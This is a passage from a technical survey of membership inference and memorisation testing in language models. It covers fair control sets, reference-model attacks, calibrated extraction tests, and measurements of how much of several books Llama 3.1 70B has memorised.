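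The subtraction assumes that the substitute reacts to the differences between the groups as the target model would have if it had never seen the members. SAP-RPT-1-OSS was trained on real tables with more than 150 rows, so it may handle all such tables differently from smaller ones, even tables it has never seen. The substitute was not trained on such tables, so the subtraction would count this effect as leakage. A closer substitute would have the same design as the target and be trained on other real tables with more than 150 rows.

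Wahdany and colleagues found that the classifier relied on mostly different measurements for the target and the substitute. They take this as further evidence that membership signals are distinct from the shift. But the same difference would appear if the shift affected the two models differently, in which case the substitute's score would be the wrong amount to subtract.

The direction of the shift can also matter. In a harder version of the audit, the auditor knows only non-members and looks for tables that stand out from them. The target, SAP-RPT-1-OSS, scored 0.652, and the substitute scored 0.442, which is below the chance level of 0.5. The reported excess is the difference between the two scores, 0.210, but the target exceeded chance by only 0.152. The larger figure is right only if the target would also have scored 0.442 without any leakage.

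Even with an ideal substitute, AUCs do not add up. If the substitute already scores 0.95, a model that leaks everything can show an excess of at most 0.05. Below that ceiling, subtraction can still understate leakage, because a classifier that already has one good clue gains less from a second. Suppose the evidence from the shift and the evidence from leakage are independent, both follow normal distributions, and the classifier combines them as well as possible. If z is the point below which a standard normal distribution has a share of its values equal to the AUC, then

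z_total² = z_shift² + z_leak².

For TabDPT, the AUCs of 0.695 and 0.611 correspond to z values of 0.51 and 0.28, so z_leak is about 0.43. Leakage of that strength alone would give an AUC of about 0.66, whereas adding the excess of 0.084 to the random-guess baseline of 0.5 gives only 0.58. TabDPT's scores are too uncertain for 0.66 to be a reliable estimate, but the gap shows how much the method of correction matters. Cebere and colleagues base one of their corrections on the same principle, treating the shift and the leakage as two successive sources of evidence about membership.

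No correction works well if the members and non-members have nothing in common. Even and colleagues call this requirement *overlap*, meaning that for every kind of member there must be some chance of finding a similar non-member. WikiMIA has no overlap in date, and the SAP-RPT-1-OSS test has none in table size. Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Shift-aware score transport for privacy auditing without retraining*, try to relax the requirement. They learn how an attack's score depends on the content of the available non-members, and use this to predict how non-members resembling the members would have scored. Where there are no similar non-members, the prediction is an extrapolation. To estimate its error, they test the method on the non-members alone, predicting the scores of those most like the members from the scores of the rest. They then lower their estimate of leakage to allow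 for that error.

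## How can fair non-members be found for a model that is already trained?

The cleanest control set for a language model comes from a random split made before training. The developer removes duplicates from the collected documents, sets aside a random few per cent and trains on the rest, so the two groups differ only by chance. Meeus and colleagues point out that this is feasible even for expensive models, because it takes only one training run. But nobody can make this split after training, and outsiders can use it only if the developer publishes both parts.

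Few developers release their training data. Anyone can download the Llama and Qwen models, for example, but not the data behind them, so an outsider can't confirm that a particular text was missing from training. A tester can still take such a model, train it further on a random half of a small dataset and attack the resulting model. The other half provides fair non-members, but the experiment measures leakage from the further training, not from the original data.

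Developers have released both training data and held-out documents for some models, mostly research models such as Pythia, GPT-Neo and OLMo. Pythia and GPT-Neo were trained on the Pile, a collection of web pages, papers, code and other text. On the Pile's random split, Meeus and colleagues' word-count classifier was barely better than chance at telling training documents from held-out ones.

Even a random split is imperfect, because much of the text on the internet is duplicated. Duan and colleagues found that, on average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in held-out Wikipedia articles also occurred in the Pile's training set. For computer code, the figure was 76.9%. If an attack flags a held-out program with that much overlap as a member, the answer is marked wrong, even though the model trained on most of the program. Testers therefore want to remove overlapping texts, but removing them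 after the split can make the split unfair.

### Removing duplicates from only one side

Suppose a collection contains two identical copies of a rare document, and each copy is equally likely to land in the training part or the held-out part. The tester removes repeats within the training part, then removes every held-out text that also occurs in training, but doesn't compare the held-out texts with one another.

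| Where the two copies land | Chance | Copies left in training | Copies left in held-out part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in training | 25% | 1 | 0 |
| One in each | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Both held out | 25% | 0 | 2 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 0.5 |

On average, a document without a duplicate contributes half a copy to the members and half to the non-members. The duplicated document is 1.5 times as common among members as among non-members, even though the original split was random.

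Real held-out parts are much smaller, which makes the distortion worse. If only 1% of documents are held out, a pair of copies leaves 0.0002 held-out copies on average, compared with 0.01 for a single document. Texts with two copies are then 50 times rarer among the non-members than they should be, while their share of the members hardly changes. The few pairs that remain among the non-members appear twice, which never happens among the members.

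Wang and colleagues recommend removing duplicates from the whole collection before splitting it, so that each pair of duplicates becomes one document with the usual chance of landing on either side of the split. This can't be done for a model that is already trained.

Light cleaning after the split does less harm. Duan and colleagues made one version of their test set by removing only the held-out texts that shared more than 80% of their 13-word sequences with the training data. Meeus and colleagues found that word counts scored close to 0.5 on six of seven sources in this version, but 0.68 on code. Word counts did much better on the strictest version, which removed texts that shared more than 20% of their seven-word sequences with the training data. Light cleaning therefore gives a usable control set for most sources, but some of its "non-members" may still consist largely of training text.

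### Splitting the training data at a checkpoint

Wang and colleagues obtain a random split of members and non-members from a past training run. Developers typically cut their text into examples of equal length, shuffle them, and train the model on them in that order. Some also publish *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved during training. At any checkpoint during the first pass through the data, the examples already used for training are members and the rest are non-members. The shuffle makes each example's group a matter of chance. If the developer removed duplicates before shuffling, this affected both groups alike.

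Pythia trained for 143,000 steps, or about one and a half passes through its data. Wang and colleagues attacked the checkpoint at step 97,000. They sampled members from the data used before that step and non-members from the data used in the next 1,500 steps, which end roughly where the first pass does. They could not use data from later steps because it repeats examples the model had already trained on.

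They first looked for visible differences between the groups. They trained several blind classifiers on 4,000 examples, using word counts and more advanced representations of the text, and tested them on 1,000 other examples from each group. The classifiers did about as well as random guessing, with AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505.

The six attacks found no significant signal either. Wang and colleagues ran them on five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and no AUC was significantly above 0.5, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.025. On OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, the best attack reached 0.521, which is also within the margin. These results rule out a strong signal, but the tests could easily have missed a true AUC of 0.53.

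The MoPe attack, which slightly alters the model's parameters and measures how its predictions change, stood out by identifying 2.5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate on the smallest model. But with 1,000 non-members, only about ten of them determine the threshold. Luck alone would produce a figure that high in roughly one comparison in 100, and Wang and colleagues made 30 comparisons. On the largest model, MoPe identified only 0.6% of members.

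The method works only if the developer has published the training data, its exact order and the checkpoints. It also tests individual training examples rather than whole documents. A long document can be split into several examples, and shuffling can put some of them before the checkpoint and some after it. A non-member may then come from a text that the model has partly trained on, which makes members and non-members harder to tell apart.

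### Matching members to non-members

The checkpoint method covers only the first pass through the main training data. Developers now usually add a second stage, *mid-training*, on a smaller selection of high-quality text, and then *post-training*, which teaches the model to follow instructions. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) covers all three stages with matched groups built for OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data.

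They first gathered candidate non-members from nine sources, taking texts that OLMo 2's developers had either held out or left unused. They then searched the full training data for every sequence of 13 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in each text, and discarded the text if 20% or more of its sequences appeared there. The remaining texts had an average overlap of 5.3%.

Next, they looked for members that resembled these texts in three ways:

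- *Quality.* OLMo 2's developers had filtered some sources by a quality score. Shi and colleagues chose non-members that had just failed the filter and members that had just passed it. For web pages, the average scores were 0.01809 and 0.01811.
- *Date.* Where texts had dates, the two groups had to have a similar average date and a similar spread.
- *Wording.* The two groups had to use the same tokens about equally often.

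To compare wording, let p(w) and q(w) be the shares of token w in the two groups, and m(w) their average. The distance between the groups is

JSD = ½ Σ p(w)·log₂(p(w)/m(w)) + ½ Σ q(w)·log₂(q(w)/m(w)),

which is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the groups have no token in common. A search program tried many selections of members to make this distance and the difference in dates as small as possible, while keeping the number of texts equal and the total length nearly so. The final distances ranged from 0.01 to 0.15.

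A word-count classifier scored 0.50 on average and between 0.48 and 0.52 on every source. This check is weaker than the one on Pythia because most sources have only 100 to 450 texts in each group, and a classifier trained on so few can miss moderate differences.

The overlap filter also brings back the one-sided problem, because it limits how much non-members share with the training data but not how much members share with *other* training texts. A member may contain stock phrases that the model learned from thousands of documents, which would make it easier to predict even if the model had never trained on it. Matching single tokens removes only part of that difference.

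Shi and colleagues tested 15 attacks that need no labelled examples. The best was Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest, which compares how hard a text is for the model to predict with how much an ordinary compression program can shrink it. Its average AUC was 0.68, and the average for all 15 attacks was 0.58. Three attacks that learn from labelled members or non-members did no better.

To test how much the matching mattered, Shi and colleagues replaced the members of seven sources with randomly chosen ones, matched only in number and length. AUCs changed by up to 0.42, some rising and others falling. On web pages about mathematics, the AUC rose by 0.29 for the attack that measures how well the model predicts a text, but fell by 0.31 for Zlib. Badly chosen non-members can therefore hide a signal as well as create one, so a tester can't correct for them by assuming that the published score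 is too high.

### Why the two benchmarks differ

Both studies include the same five attacks and a model with 7 billion parameters, but Wang and colleagues used a checkpoint of the first OLMo, while Shi and colleagues used the finished OLMo 2. The table gives AUCs.

| Attack | Checkpoint split, first pass | Matched, pre-training | Matched, mid-training | Matched, post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
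| Loss (how well the model predicts the text) | 0.505 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Zlib | 0.499 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Min-K% | 0.504 | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Min-K%++ (a refinement of Min-K%) | 0.490 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| ReCaLL | 0.521 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.49 |

For pre-training data, the two studies' scores differ by only 0.01 to 0.09. The larger scores come from the later stages, mostly from three sets of problems and solutions written for teaching or testing mathematics, such as GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. The more effective attacks (overall average of at least 0.60) scored 0.86 on these sets and 0.59 on everything else. Without the mathematics sets, the averages for the three stages were 0.57, 0.61 and 0.55, so training stage made little difference.

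Mathematical content alone does not explain this, because ordinary web pages about mathematics scored only 0.57. Repetition does not explain it either. Members from the general web pages occurred nine times each in the training data but scored 0.62, while one of the mathematics sets averaged 1.25 copies and scored 0.90.

ReCaLL's 0.29 also comes from the mathematics. ReCaLL puts a known non-member in front of the text, on the assumption that this disturbs the model's predictions more for members. School problems all follow the same format, so the extra problem served as a worked example and improved the predictions instead. On GSM8K the AUC was 0.10, so ReCaLL ranked about 90% of member/non-member pairs in the wrong order.

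Duplicated texts may account for some of the remaining gap in pre-training. In the checkpoint test, the model had trained on each member once, in deduplicated data, whereas Shi and colleagues included texts that occurred many times. The published scores don't separate any extra signal from duplicates, which is real leakage, from any extra signal created by the one-sided overlap filter, which is not.

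The effect of model size is just as hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues found that attacks did not improve between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. In OLMo 2, the average score for the more effective attacks rose from 0.61 at 1 billion parameters to 0.68 at 13 billion and 0.69 at 32 billion. But the two largest models were trained on the mid-training mathematics data two to four times, and the smaller ones only once. This repetition may explain part of the increase, but it can't explain the rise in Zlib's mid-training score from 0.67 at 1 billion parameters to 0.76 at 7 billion.

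Neither benchmark's results can be generalized to all language models. The checkpoint result applies to text that a model was trained on only once, as part of a broad mixture. The 0.68 is an average over sources, and the same attack can do very well on some of them and hardly better than chance on others.

### Attacks with reference models

The attacks in both benchmarks take little compute, and most of them mainly measure how predictable a text is. A poor score may mean that the model retained nothing of the text, or that the attack can't distinguish a memorised text from one that is easy to predict.

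Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested a much more expensive attack, the *likelihood ratio attack* (LiRA). They began with a pool of web texts and trained 128 *reference models*, each on a random half of it. About 64 of these models had therefore trained on any given text, and about 64 had not. The attacker measures how well each reference model predicts the text, which gives two sets of scores, and then checks which set the target model's score fits better:

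Λ = Pr(score | trained on the text) / Pr(score | not trained on the text).

A likelihood ratio above 1 suggests membership. An easy text scores well on all the reference models, so LiRA does not misclassify it as a member. Splitting the texts into random halves also provides fair non-members, since every text has the same chance of being one.

Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. When each model made one pass through the amount of data usually recommended for its size, the LiRA attack's AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699, with no steady trend across model sizes. The AUC reached 0.753 for a 140-million-parameter model after one pass through about 1 million texts, roughly a seventh of the recommended number. When all models were trained on the same amount of data, larger ones leaked more.

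Repeating the training data also raised the attack's AUC. It was 0.620 against a model trained for one pass over a full dataset, and 0.744 against a model of the same design trained for two passes over half of it, which is the same amount of training.

An ordinary attacker cannot train 128 models like the target, each on a random half of the same data. The experiment shows that one pass over the data can leave detectable traces, so a score of 0.5 from an attack that uses little compute does not prove that there are none. But Hayes and colleagues used different models from Wang and colleagues, so it is unclear whether Pythia had such traces.

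Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, compared attacks that need little computation with attacks that need much more, using the same model and texts. They repeated the mid-training of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 with the original data in the original order, but replaced about 0.2% of the examples. The replacements came from 7,814 pairs of documents similar in source, length and difficulty, and they chose which document of each pair to insert by coin toss. The developers' own run, which used neither document, showed how the model would have behaved without them.

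The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had never met before and that went in only once.

| What the attacker compares the model with | AUC |
|---|---|
| Nothing (best cheap attack) | 0.566 |
| The published checkpoint from before mid-training | 0.603 |
| A model trained on the original data in another random order | 0.745 |
| The developers' run, identical apart from the replaced examples | 0.767 |

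Min-K% scored 0.527 and Zlib 0.517, close to the results on Pythia, even though predictability rose more for the inserted document than for its partner in 85% of pairs. These low-compute attacks missed most of this difference because the two documents in a pair were about equally hard to predict.

The choice of attack also changes which data appear to leak most. Min-K% had an AUC of only 0.513 on posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. An attack that used the developers' run for comparison had an AUC of 0.962 on the same posts and 0.718 on scientific papers.

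Fair non-members are still needed even with a near-perfect reference model. About 90% of the inserted text came from scientific papers, and the new model became better at predicting papers that were in neither run. This gain was almost twice the extra gain from inserting a particular paper. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 papers they had never inserted with Stack Exchange posts as non-members, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. With proper matching, 13 pairs were enough to detect real training on a collection with 80% probability, at a 5% risk of a false alarm.

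### What AUC leaves out

An AUC of 0.767 sounds useful, but at a 1% false-positive rate the same attack caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents. Precision again depends on π, the share of members among the texts examined:

precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR).

If half the texts are members, 79% of the flags are correct. That falls to 17% if 5% of the texts are members, and to less than 1% if 0.2% are. Banaei and colleagues therefore suggest that studies that report only AUC should claim to detect training on a collection, not on a single document.

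AUC and the true-positive rate can move in opposite directions. Hayes and colleagues trained a model on the same data for ten passes, and the attack's AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last. But at very low false-positive rates, the attack caught fewer members after the later passes than after the earlier ones.

Baidoo and Diboo (2026) argue in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* that accuracy and AUC are not enough to judge these attacks. They want every study to report the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 1% or less, a random-guess baseline, and the *calibration error*. Calibration error measures how well an attack's probabilities match the actual rate of membership, for example whether 80% of the texts it rates as 80% likely to be members really are members. They also call for a unified benchmark that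 accounts for differences in model design and evaluates stages such as pre-training and fine-tuning separately.

They concede that accuracy and AUC are familiar and make studies easier to reproduce. More importantly, they note that true- and false-positive rates can't distinguish memorisation from a badly built test set either.

Baidoo and Diboo's own proposal, a combined score called HALOB-MIA, can give a perfect attack and an uninformative one the same result. The method trains a classifier on five signals of leakage, gives each text a membership score between 0 and 1, and averages the scores over members and non-members together. If the groups are equally large, an attack that gives every member 1 and every non-member 0 averages 0.5, and so does one that gives every text 0.5. Baidoo and Diboo report no experiment with the score. Their worked example instead compares the averages of the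 two groups, which would distinguish these attacks.

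## When does reproduced text show memorisation?

When a language model reproduces a passage word for word, that looks like stronger evidence of memorisation than a membership score. The usual test for this is *discoverable extraction*. The tester prompts the model with the first part of a passage from the training data and lets it continue by *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most likely next token. If the continuation matches the rest of the passage exactly, the tester counts the passage as extracted.

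A language model's output can match its training data even when the model hasn't memorised the matching text. A person can continue "1, 2, 3, 4" without having memorised a document that contains the sequence, and a model can do the same with legal formulas and stock phrases. The tester therefore has to measure how often the model reproduces comparable text that was not in its training data.

### Reproducing text from outside the training data

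The simplest way to make a model output a text is to put the text in the prompt. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions, to repeat the first 50 tokens of each of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data. It repeated 70.1% of these passages exactly, and 70.6% of passages from 3,000 entries that postdate its training data. A tester who tried only the first group could have reported a 70% extraction rate, although the model was just copying from the prompt.

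Carlini and colleagues noticed in 2021 that their definition of extraction would count such cases, and excluded them by using only short prompts. Predictable text still produced false positives, including the numbers from 1 to 100 and repetitions of "I love you".

Schwarzschild and colleagues propose counting a text as memorised if a prompt shorter than the text makes the model output it. A program searches for such a prompt by trying combinations of tokens, and the prompt it finds is usually gibberish. Cooper and colleagues tried this on Llama 2 13B with a famous line from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", and found a 14-token prompt for the 17-token sentence. They also tried a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training data end, and found a 22-token prompt.

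The Brunson result has two weaknesses. First, Cooper and colleagues had to loosen the rule for success, because the original software often reported prompts that did not produce the sentence. They required an average probability of at least 90% per token, which for 23 tokens guarantees only about a 9% chance of getting the whole sentence. Second, the prompt contains several of Brunson's own words, including "worst" and "possible scenario", so it works partly as a scrambled request to repeat them, which Schwarzschild and colleagues' rule does not forbid. Llama 2 may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but a short prompt that produces it does not prove this.

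As controls, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested their method on random strings and sentences from recent news articles, and it never found a short prompt that reproduced either. But they ran these controls only on Pythia models, while their main results came from other models, and neither kind of control resembled a famous quotation.

### A test with matched controls

Cooper and colleagues turn the comparison into a formal test. The tester gathers N control passages that were not in the training data but otherwise resemble the *candidate*, the passage under suspicion, and scores every passage by the same method. A convenient score is the probability that the model produces the passage's ending given its beginning. The tester can calculate this without generating text by running the passage through the model and multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the ending.

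The tester then counts the controls that score at least as high as the candidate and computes

p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high) / (N + 1).

If p is no higher than an error rate chosen in advance, the tester claims that the model has memorised the candidate.

Suppose there are 99 controls and the chosen error rate is 5%.

| Controls scoring at least as high as the candidate | p | Claim memorisation? |
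|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/100 = 1% | Yes |
| 4 | 5/100 = 5% | Yes |
| 5 | 6/100 = 6% | No |
| 40 | 41/100 = 41% | No |

The candidate must therefore score higher than the fifth-highest control, which limits false claims to 5%. If the candidate was not in the training data, it is like the controls and equally likely to hold any rank among the 100 passages, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five. A tie with a control counts against the candidate, so ties can only make false claims rarer.

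The number of controls limits how strict the test can be. With 99 controls, the p-value cannot fall below 1%. A tester who wants an error rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 controls.

The 5% is also an average over all the sets of controls the tester might have drawn. All 99 may happen to be unusually hard to predict, which sets the bar too low. If the tester draws the controls independently, about one set in 20 will produce a bar that at least 9% of all non-members would clear. Larger sets reduce this problem. With 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, about one set in 20 will produce a bar that at least 0.18% would clear.

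The error rate applies to each candidate separately, so the expected number of false claims grows with the number of candidates checked. To keep the chance of any false claim below 5% across 5,000 candidates, a tester using the simplest correction would need about 100,000 controls.

#### When the guarantee holds

The argument depends on *exchangeability*. If the candidate is a non-member, swapping its score with any control's score must not change the joint distribution of the scores. The tester must therefore choose and treat the controls exactly like the candidate, with the same length, format and kind of prompt.

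The controls must also be non-members. Cooper and colleagues count a near-copy of a training passage as a member, because the model has trained on its content even if a few words differ.

Control texts that are too hard to predict make the baseline too low, which leads to false claims of memorisation. Controls that were in the training data without the evaluator's knowledge can raise the baseline and hide real memorisation.

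The test needs no special rule to exclude "repeat after me" prompts. These prompts raise the scores of both controls and candidates, so the threshold rises too and the tester does not claim memorisation. The same happens with counting sequences and other predictable text, provided the controls are equally predictable.

A candidate that fails the test may still be memorised, because a different prompt might lead the model to reproduce it. The test limits false claims of memorisation but not how much memorisation it misses. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) report settings in which they could not extract any training text, yet membership inference scored 0.97, where 0.5 is chance.

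### Short and long endings on Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the base version of OLMo 2 32B. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in the training data, dated January 2021 to December 2023, and 5,000 control passages from entries dated 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and had it generate the next 10 or 50.

| Length of ending | Members reproduced exactly | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of the member rate |
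|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

Greedy decoding either reproduces an ending or does not, so every reproduced passage gets the same score and the tester has no threshold to adjust. The test's resulting error rate is called the *false-positive floor*, and it is calculated by adding one to the number of reproduced controls and dividing by 5,001. For 10-token endings, 91 controls were reproduced, which gives a floor of 1.84%.

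In the 10-token test, the model reproduced 377 member passages, and predictability alone could account for about 92 of them. The comparison does not identify which 92, and some of them may be memorised as well as predictable. But a researcher who tested only members would have attributed all 377 to memorisation. Subtracting the floor from the member rate leaves an excess risk of 5.7 percentage points.

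Very short endings are worse evidence of memorisation. When the model had to produce only the next token, it was right for 65% of members and 58% of controls.

For 50-token endings, the floor comes from a single control passage. Cooper and colleagues found that this passage repeated text from before 2024, so it was not a genuine non-member and the true floor is probably even lower. An exact 50-token match is therefore good evidence of memorisation, at least for text like this.

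#### Comparing lengths at the same error rate

The two rows of the table have very different error rates, so the higher figure for short endings (5.7 points, against 0.7) doesn't necessarily mean that they reveal more memorisation. Cooper and colleagues could set both error rates to about 0.1% because they used probabilities instead of greedy decoding.

| Length of ending | Probability needed to pass | Members that pass, minus the error rate |
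|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 95% | 1.06% |
| 50 tokens | 0.00089% | 2.64% |

Many 10-token endings have a probability near 1 even if the model has never trained on them, for example when they complete a fixed phrase, so a memorised one stands out only if its probability is also very close to 1. Hardly any unseen 50-token ending has a noticeable probability, so one that the model would produce once in 100,000 attempts stands out. At the same error rate, 50-token endings reveal more than twice as much memorisation as 10-token endings.

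A few bad controls can distort such results. Cooper and colleagues found older text in 12 of their 5,000 controls, including the two highest-scoring ones. At the strictest error rate, where a member has to score higher than every control, removing the 12 raised the measured memorisation rate from 0.44% to 3.06%.

This cleaning can make the groups differ, just as removing duplicates from only one side can. The tester removes a control made of stock text from older pages but keeps a member passage made of the same text. The 3.06% can therefore include passages the model would reproduce even if their own entries had not been in the training data.

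The calibrated test also makes it easier to compare models. A larger model usually predicts all text better, so it would reproduce more passages even if it memorised nothing extra. The test corrects for this by setting each model's threshold according to how well that model predicts the controls. Using a slightly different way of sampling text and an error rate of 1%, Cooper and colleagues measured memorisation rates of 7.6%, 9.1% and 11.4% for the OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, respectively.

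### Does the gap in dates weaken the match?

All the controls are newer than all the members, and this same split made blind classifiers so successful on membership tests. If the newer entries are harder to predict, the baseline they provide is too low.

Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that some shift can remain however carefully a tester picks the controls, and that the real error rate may then exceed the stated one. They offer no correction for this, but caution that every claim of memorisation is relative to its controls, so researchers should report how they chose and cleaned them. They also warn that a recent date does not guarantee that a text is new, as the 12 contaminated controls show.

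The gap in dates between the member and control texts matters more for 10-token endings than for exact 50-token matches. If the model would have reproduced 2.5% of unseen 10-token endings from 2021 to 2023, instead of the 1.84% suggested by the 2024 controls, predictability could explain a third of the member rate instead of a quarter. For exact 50-token matches, the member rate is 18 times the floor, and a year or two of change in topics is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

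The probability-based result for 50 tokens is less reliable than the exact matches, because small differences in each token's probability multiply. If each token in the controls is 5% less likely than it would be in a perfectly matched passage, the whole ending is about 13 times less likely, and the threshold would be 13 times too low.

A closer control group would be same-year entries that the developers happened to leave out of training. Shi and colleagues' matched texts for OLMo 2 come close, but their filter against overlap introduces another difference between the groups.

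### Measuring a whole book

Copyright disputes are usually about how much of one particular book a model has memorised. The book is not a random sample from a larger population, so there is no error rate to calculate. Cooper and colleagues instead compare the book with another by the same author, published after the model's training cutoff.

One test of Llama 3.1 70B used four books from Books3, a collection of pirated books in the model's training data. The method comes from *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025). A window of 100 tokens moves through the book about 10 characters at a time. At each position, the first 50 tokens are the prompt, and the score is the probability that the model produces the other 50 exactly. The windows overlap heavily because nobody knows how the developer divided the book for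 training, and a memorised passage could start anywhere.

The control book goes through the same process, and its highest score is the threshold. The measured share of the training book is the fraction of its characters that fall in at least one ending that scores above this threshold.

A new book used as a control may quote older text that the model has memorised. Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping* (2025), the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's poem "The Raven", which the model has almost certainly memorised. A single quotation could push the bar close to 100%, and nearly all the memorised passages in *The Hunger Games* could then fall below it. Cooper and colleagues therefore examined the control books' highest-scoring passages, searched the web for earlier sources with the help of an AI model, and had a person check every passage before removing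 it. They set the bar at the highest remaining score, rounded up to the next power of ten.

| Book in the training data | Control by the same author | Bar | Share above the bar | Share at least 100,000 times above the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* (2003) | *The Secret of Secrets* (2025) | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* (2008) | *Sunrise on the Reaping* (2025) | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
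| *We Were Eight Years in Power* (2017) | *The Message* (2024) | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* (2006) | *The Oligarch's Daughter* (2025) | 10⁻²⁴ | Almost none | Almost none |

A 50-token passage has a probability of only 10⁻²¹ even when its token probabilities average about 38%. The most predictable passage in *The Secret of Secrets* comes close to this level. A passage from *The Da Vinci Code* counts as memorised if the model assigns it a higher probability than that.

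The comparison therefore depends on how well the two books match, and the match is looser than for Wikipedia. *The Da Vinci Code* has been famous for two decades, so a model could learn its characters, settings and plot from reviews, summaries and discussions of the film without memorising its sentences. This would help it predict the text. For *The Secret of Secrets*, the model would have only what the book shares with earlier ones in the series. If such knowledge made each token 26% more likely on average, the probability of a 50-token ending would rise by a factor of 100,000. The last column of the table allows for a mismatch of that size, and the share for *The Da Vinci Code* is still more than half.

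*Killer Instinct* was in the training data and is 19 years older than its control, yet only one of its windows scores above the threshold. Age and membership in Books3 therefore do not produce high scores by themselves. But *Killer Instinct* is much less famous than *The Da Vinci Code*, so this result cannot rule out an effect of fame.

Cooper and colleagues removed quotations only from the control books, so if a training book quotes an older text that the model has memorised, the quotation counts towards that book's share. This could matter for an essay collection such as *We Were Eight Years in Power*.

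### Memorised text that nobody could extract

A passage can clear the bar and still have almost no chance of appearing in the model's output. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model has probability p of generating a passage in one attempt, a 95% chance of generating it at least once requires about 3/p attempts. For a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹, that is about 3 × 10²¹ attempts. At a thousand attempts per second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

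Cooper and colleagues want to reserve the term *extractable memorisation* for passages that score above matched non-members and that the model is nearly certain to produce within a realistic number of attempts. As an illustration, they use 100,000 attempts per passage, which requires a probability of at least about 1 in 33,000 per attempt. By this standard, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word. Another 56.2% counts as memorised but falls below this probability.

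The choice of threshold greatly affects what counts as extraction. In their earlier study of 200 books and 14 models, Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted only if its probability was at least 0.1%. The threshold for *The Da Vinci Code* in the newer study is 10¹⁸ times lower. Even by the stricter threshold, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book, though most models had not memorised most books.

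#### Nearly identical text

Exact matching misses some text that a reader would recognise as a copy. In an example from *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model has a 14% chance of continuing a passage exactly, but a 36% chance of producing either the exact ending or one of two slightly different versions (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*).

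Adding up the probabilities of all the slightly different versions is infeasible, because a 50-token ending has more than a trillion versions that differ by at most two substituted tokens. Cooper and colleagues instead use *beam search*, which builds continuations one token at a time and keeps only the 20 most likely at each step. Adding up the probabilities of the finished continuations that are close enough to the original gives a lower limit on the total. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 ordinary continuations.

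If up to five token edits are allowed, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* that the model would be expected to reproduce within 100,000 attempts per passage rises from 12.3% to at least 18.7%. Beam search also recovered exact text covering 1.8% of the book that 100,000 attempts per passage would not be expected to produce, so 12.3% is not a strict upper limit on how much exact text can be extracted.

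#### What an attacker needs

All these percentages assume that the attacker already has the 50 tokens before each passage, and the 100,000 attempts are per passage. The attacker would also need a way to recognise the right continuation among the 100,000. The percentages therefore describe how much of the book the model can reproduce when prompted with the book's own text. Most outsiders who want to read an unknown text would get much less. In one exception, Cooper and colleagues extracted a nearly perfect copy of the first Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B, starting with only the book's first few words.

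Even if a memorised passage cannot be extracted, someone who already has the text and can see the probability the model assigns to it can use that probability as evidence that the passage was in the training data. This risk is closer to membership inference than to extraction.

### Is reproduction reliable evidence?

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, tested whether a model can reproduce text that was not in its training data. They trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for about 152,000 documents.

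They then deleted every exact copy of these 50-token sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models could still complete up to 40% of the deleted sequences. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a similar experiment with OLMo 2 1B, in which the retrained model completed more than 60% of 1,000 deleted sequences.

Many of these sequences come from templates. One website has pages for many surnames, and every page has the same questions about where the family came from and what its coat of arms looks like. A model trained on the page for one surname can complete the page for another. Liu and colleagues took a random sample of the sequences that the new models could still complete and found a near-copy of each one in the training data.

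They also tried stricter deletion. The strictest version removed any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with the sequences, which took out about 31% of the training data. The new model still completed about 1% of the sequences, mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

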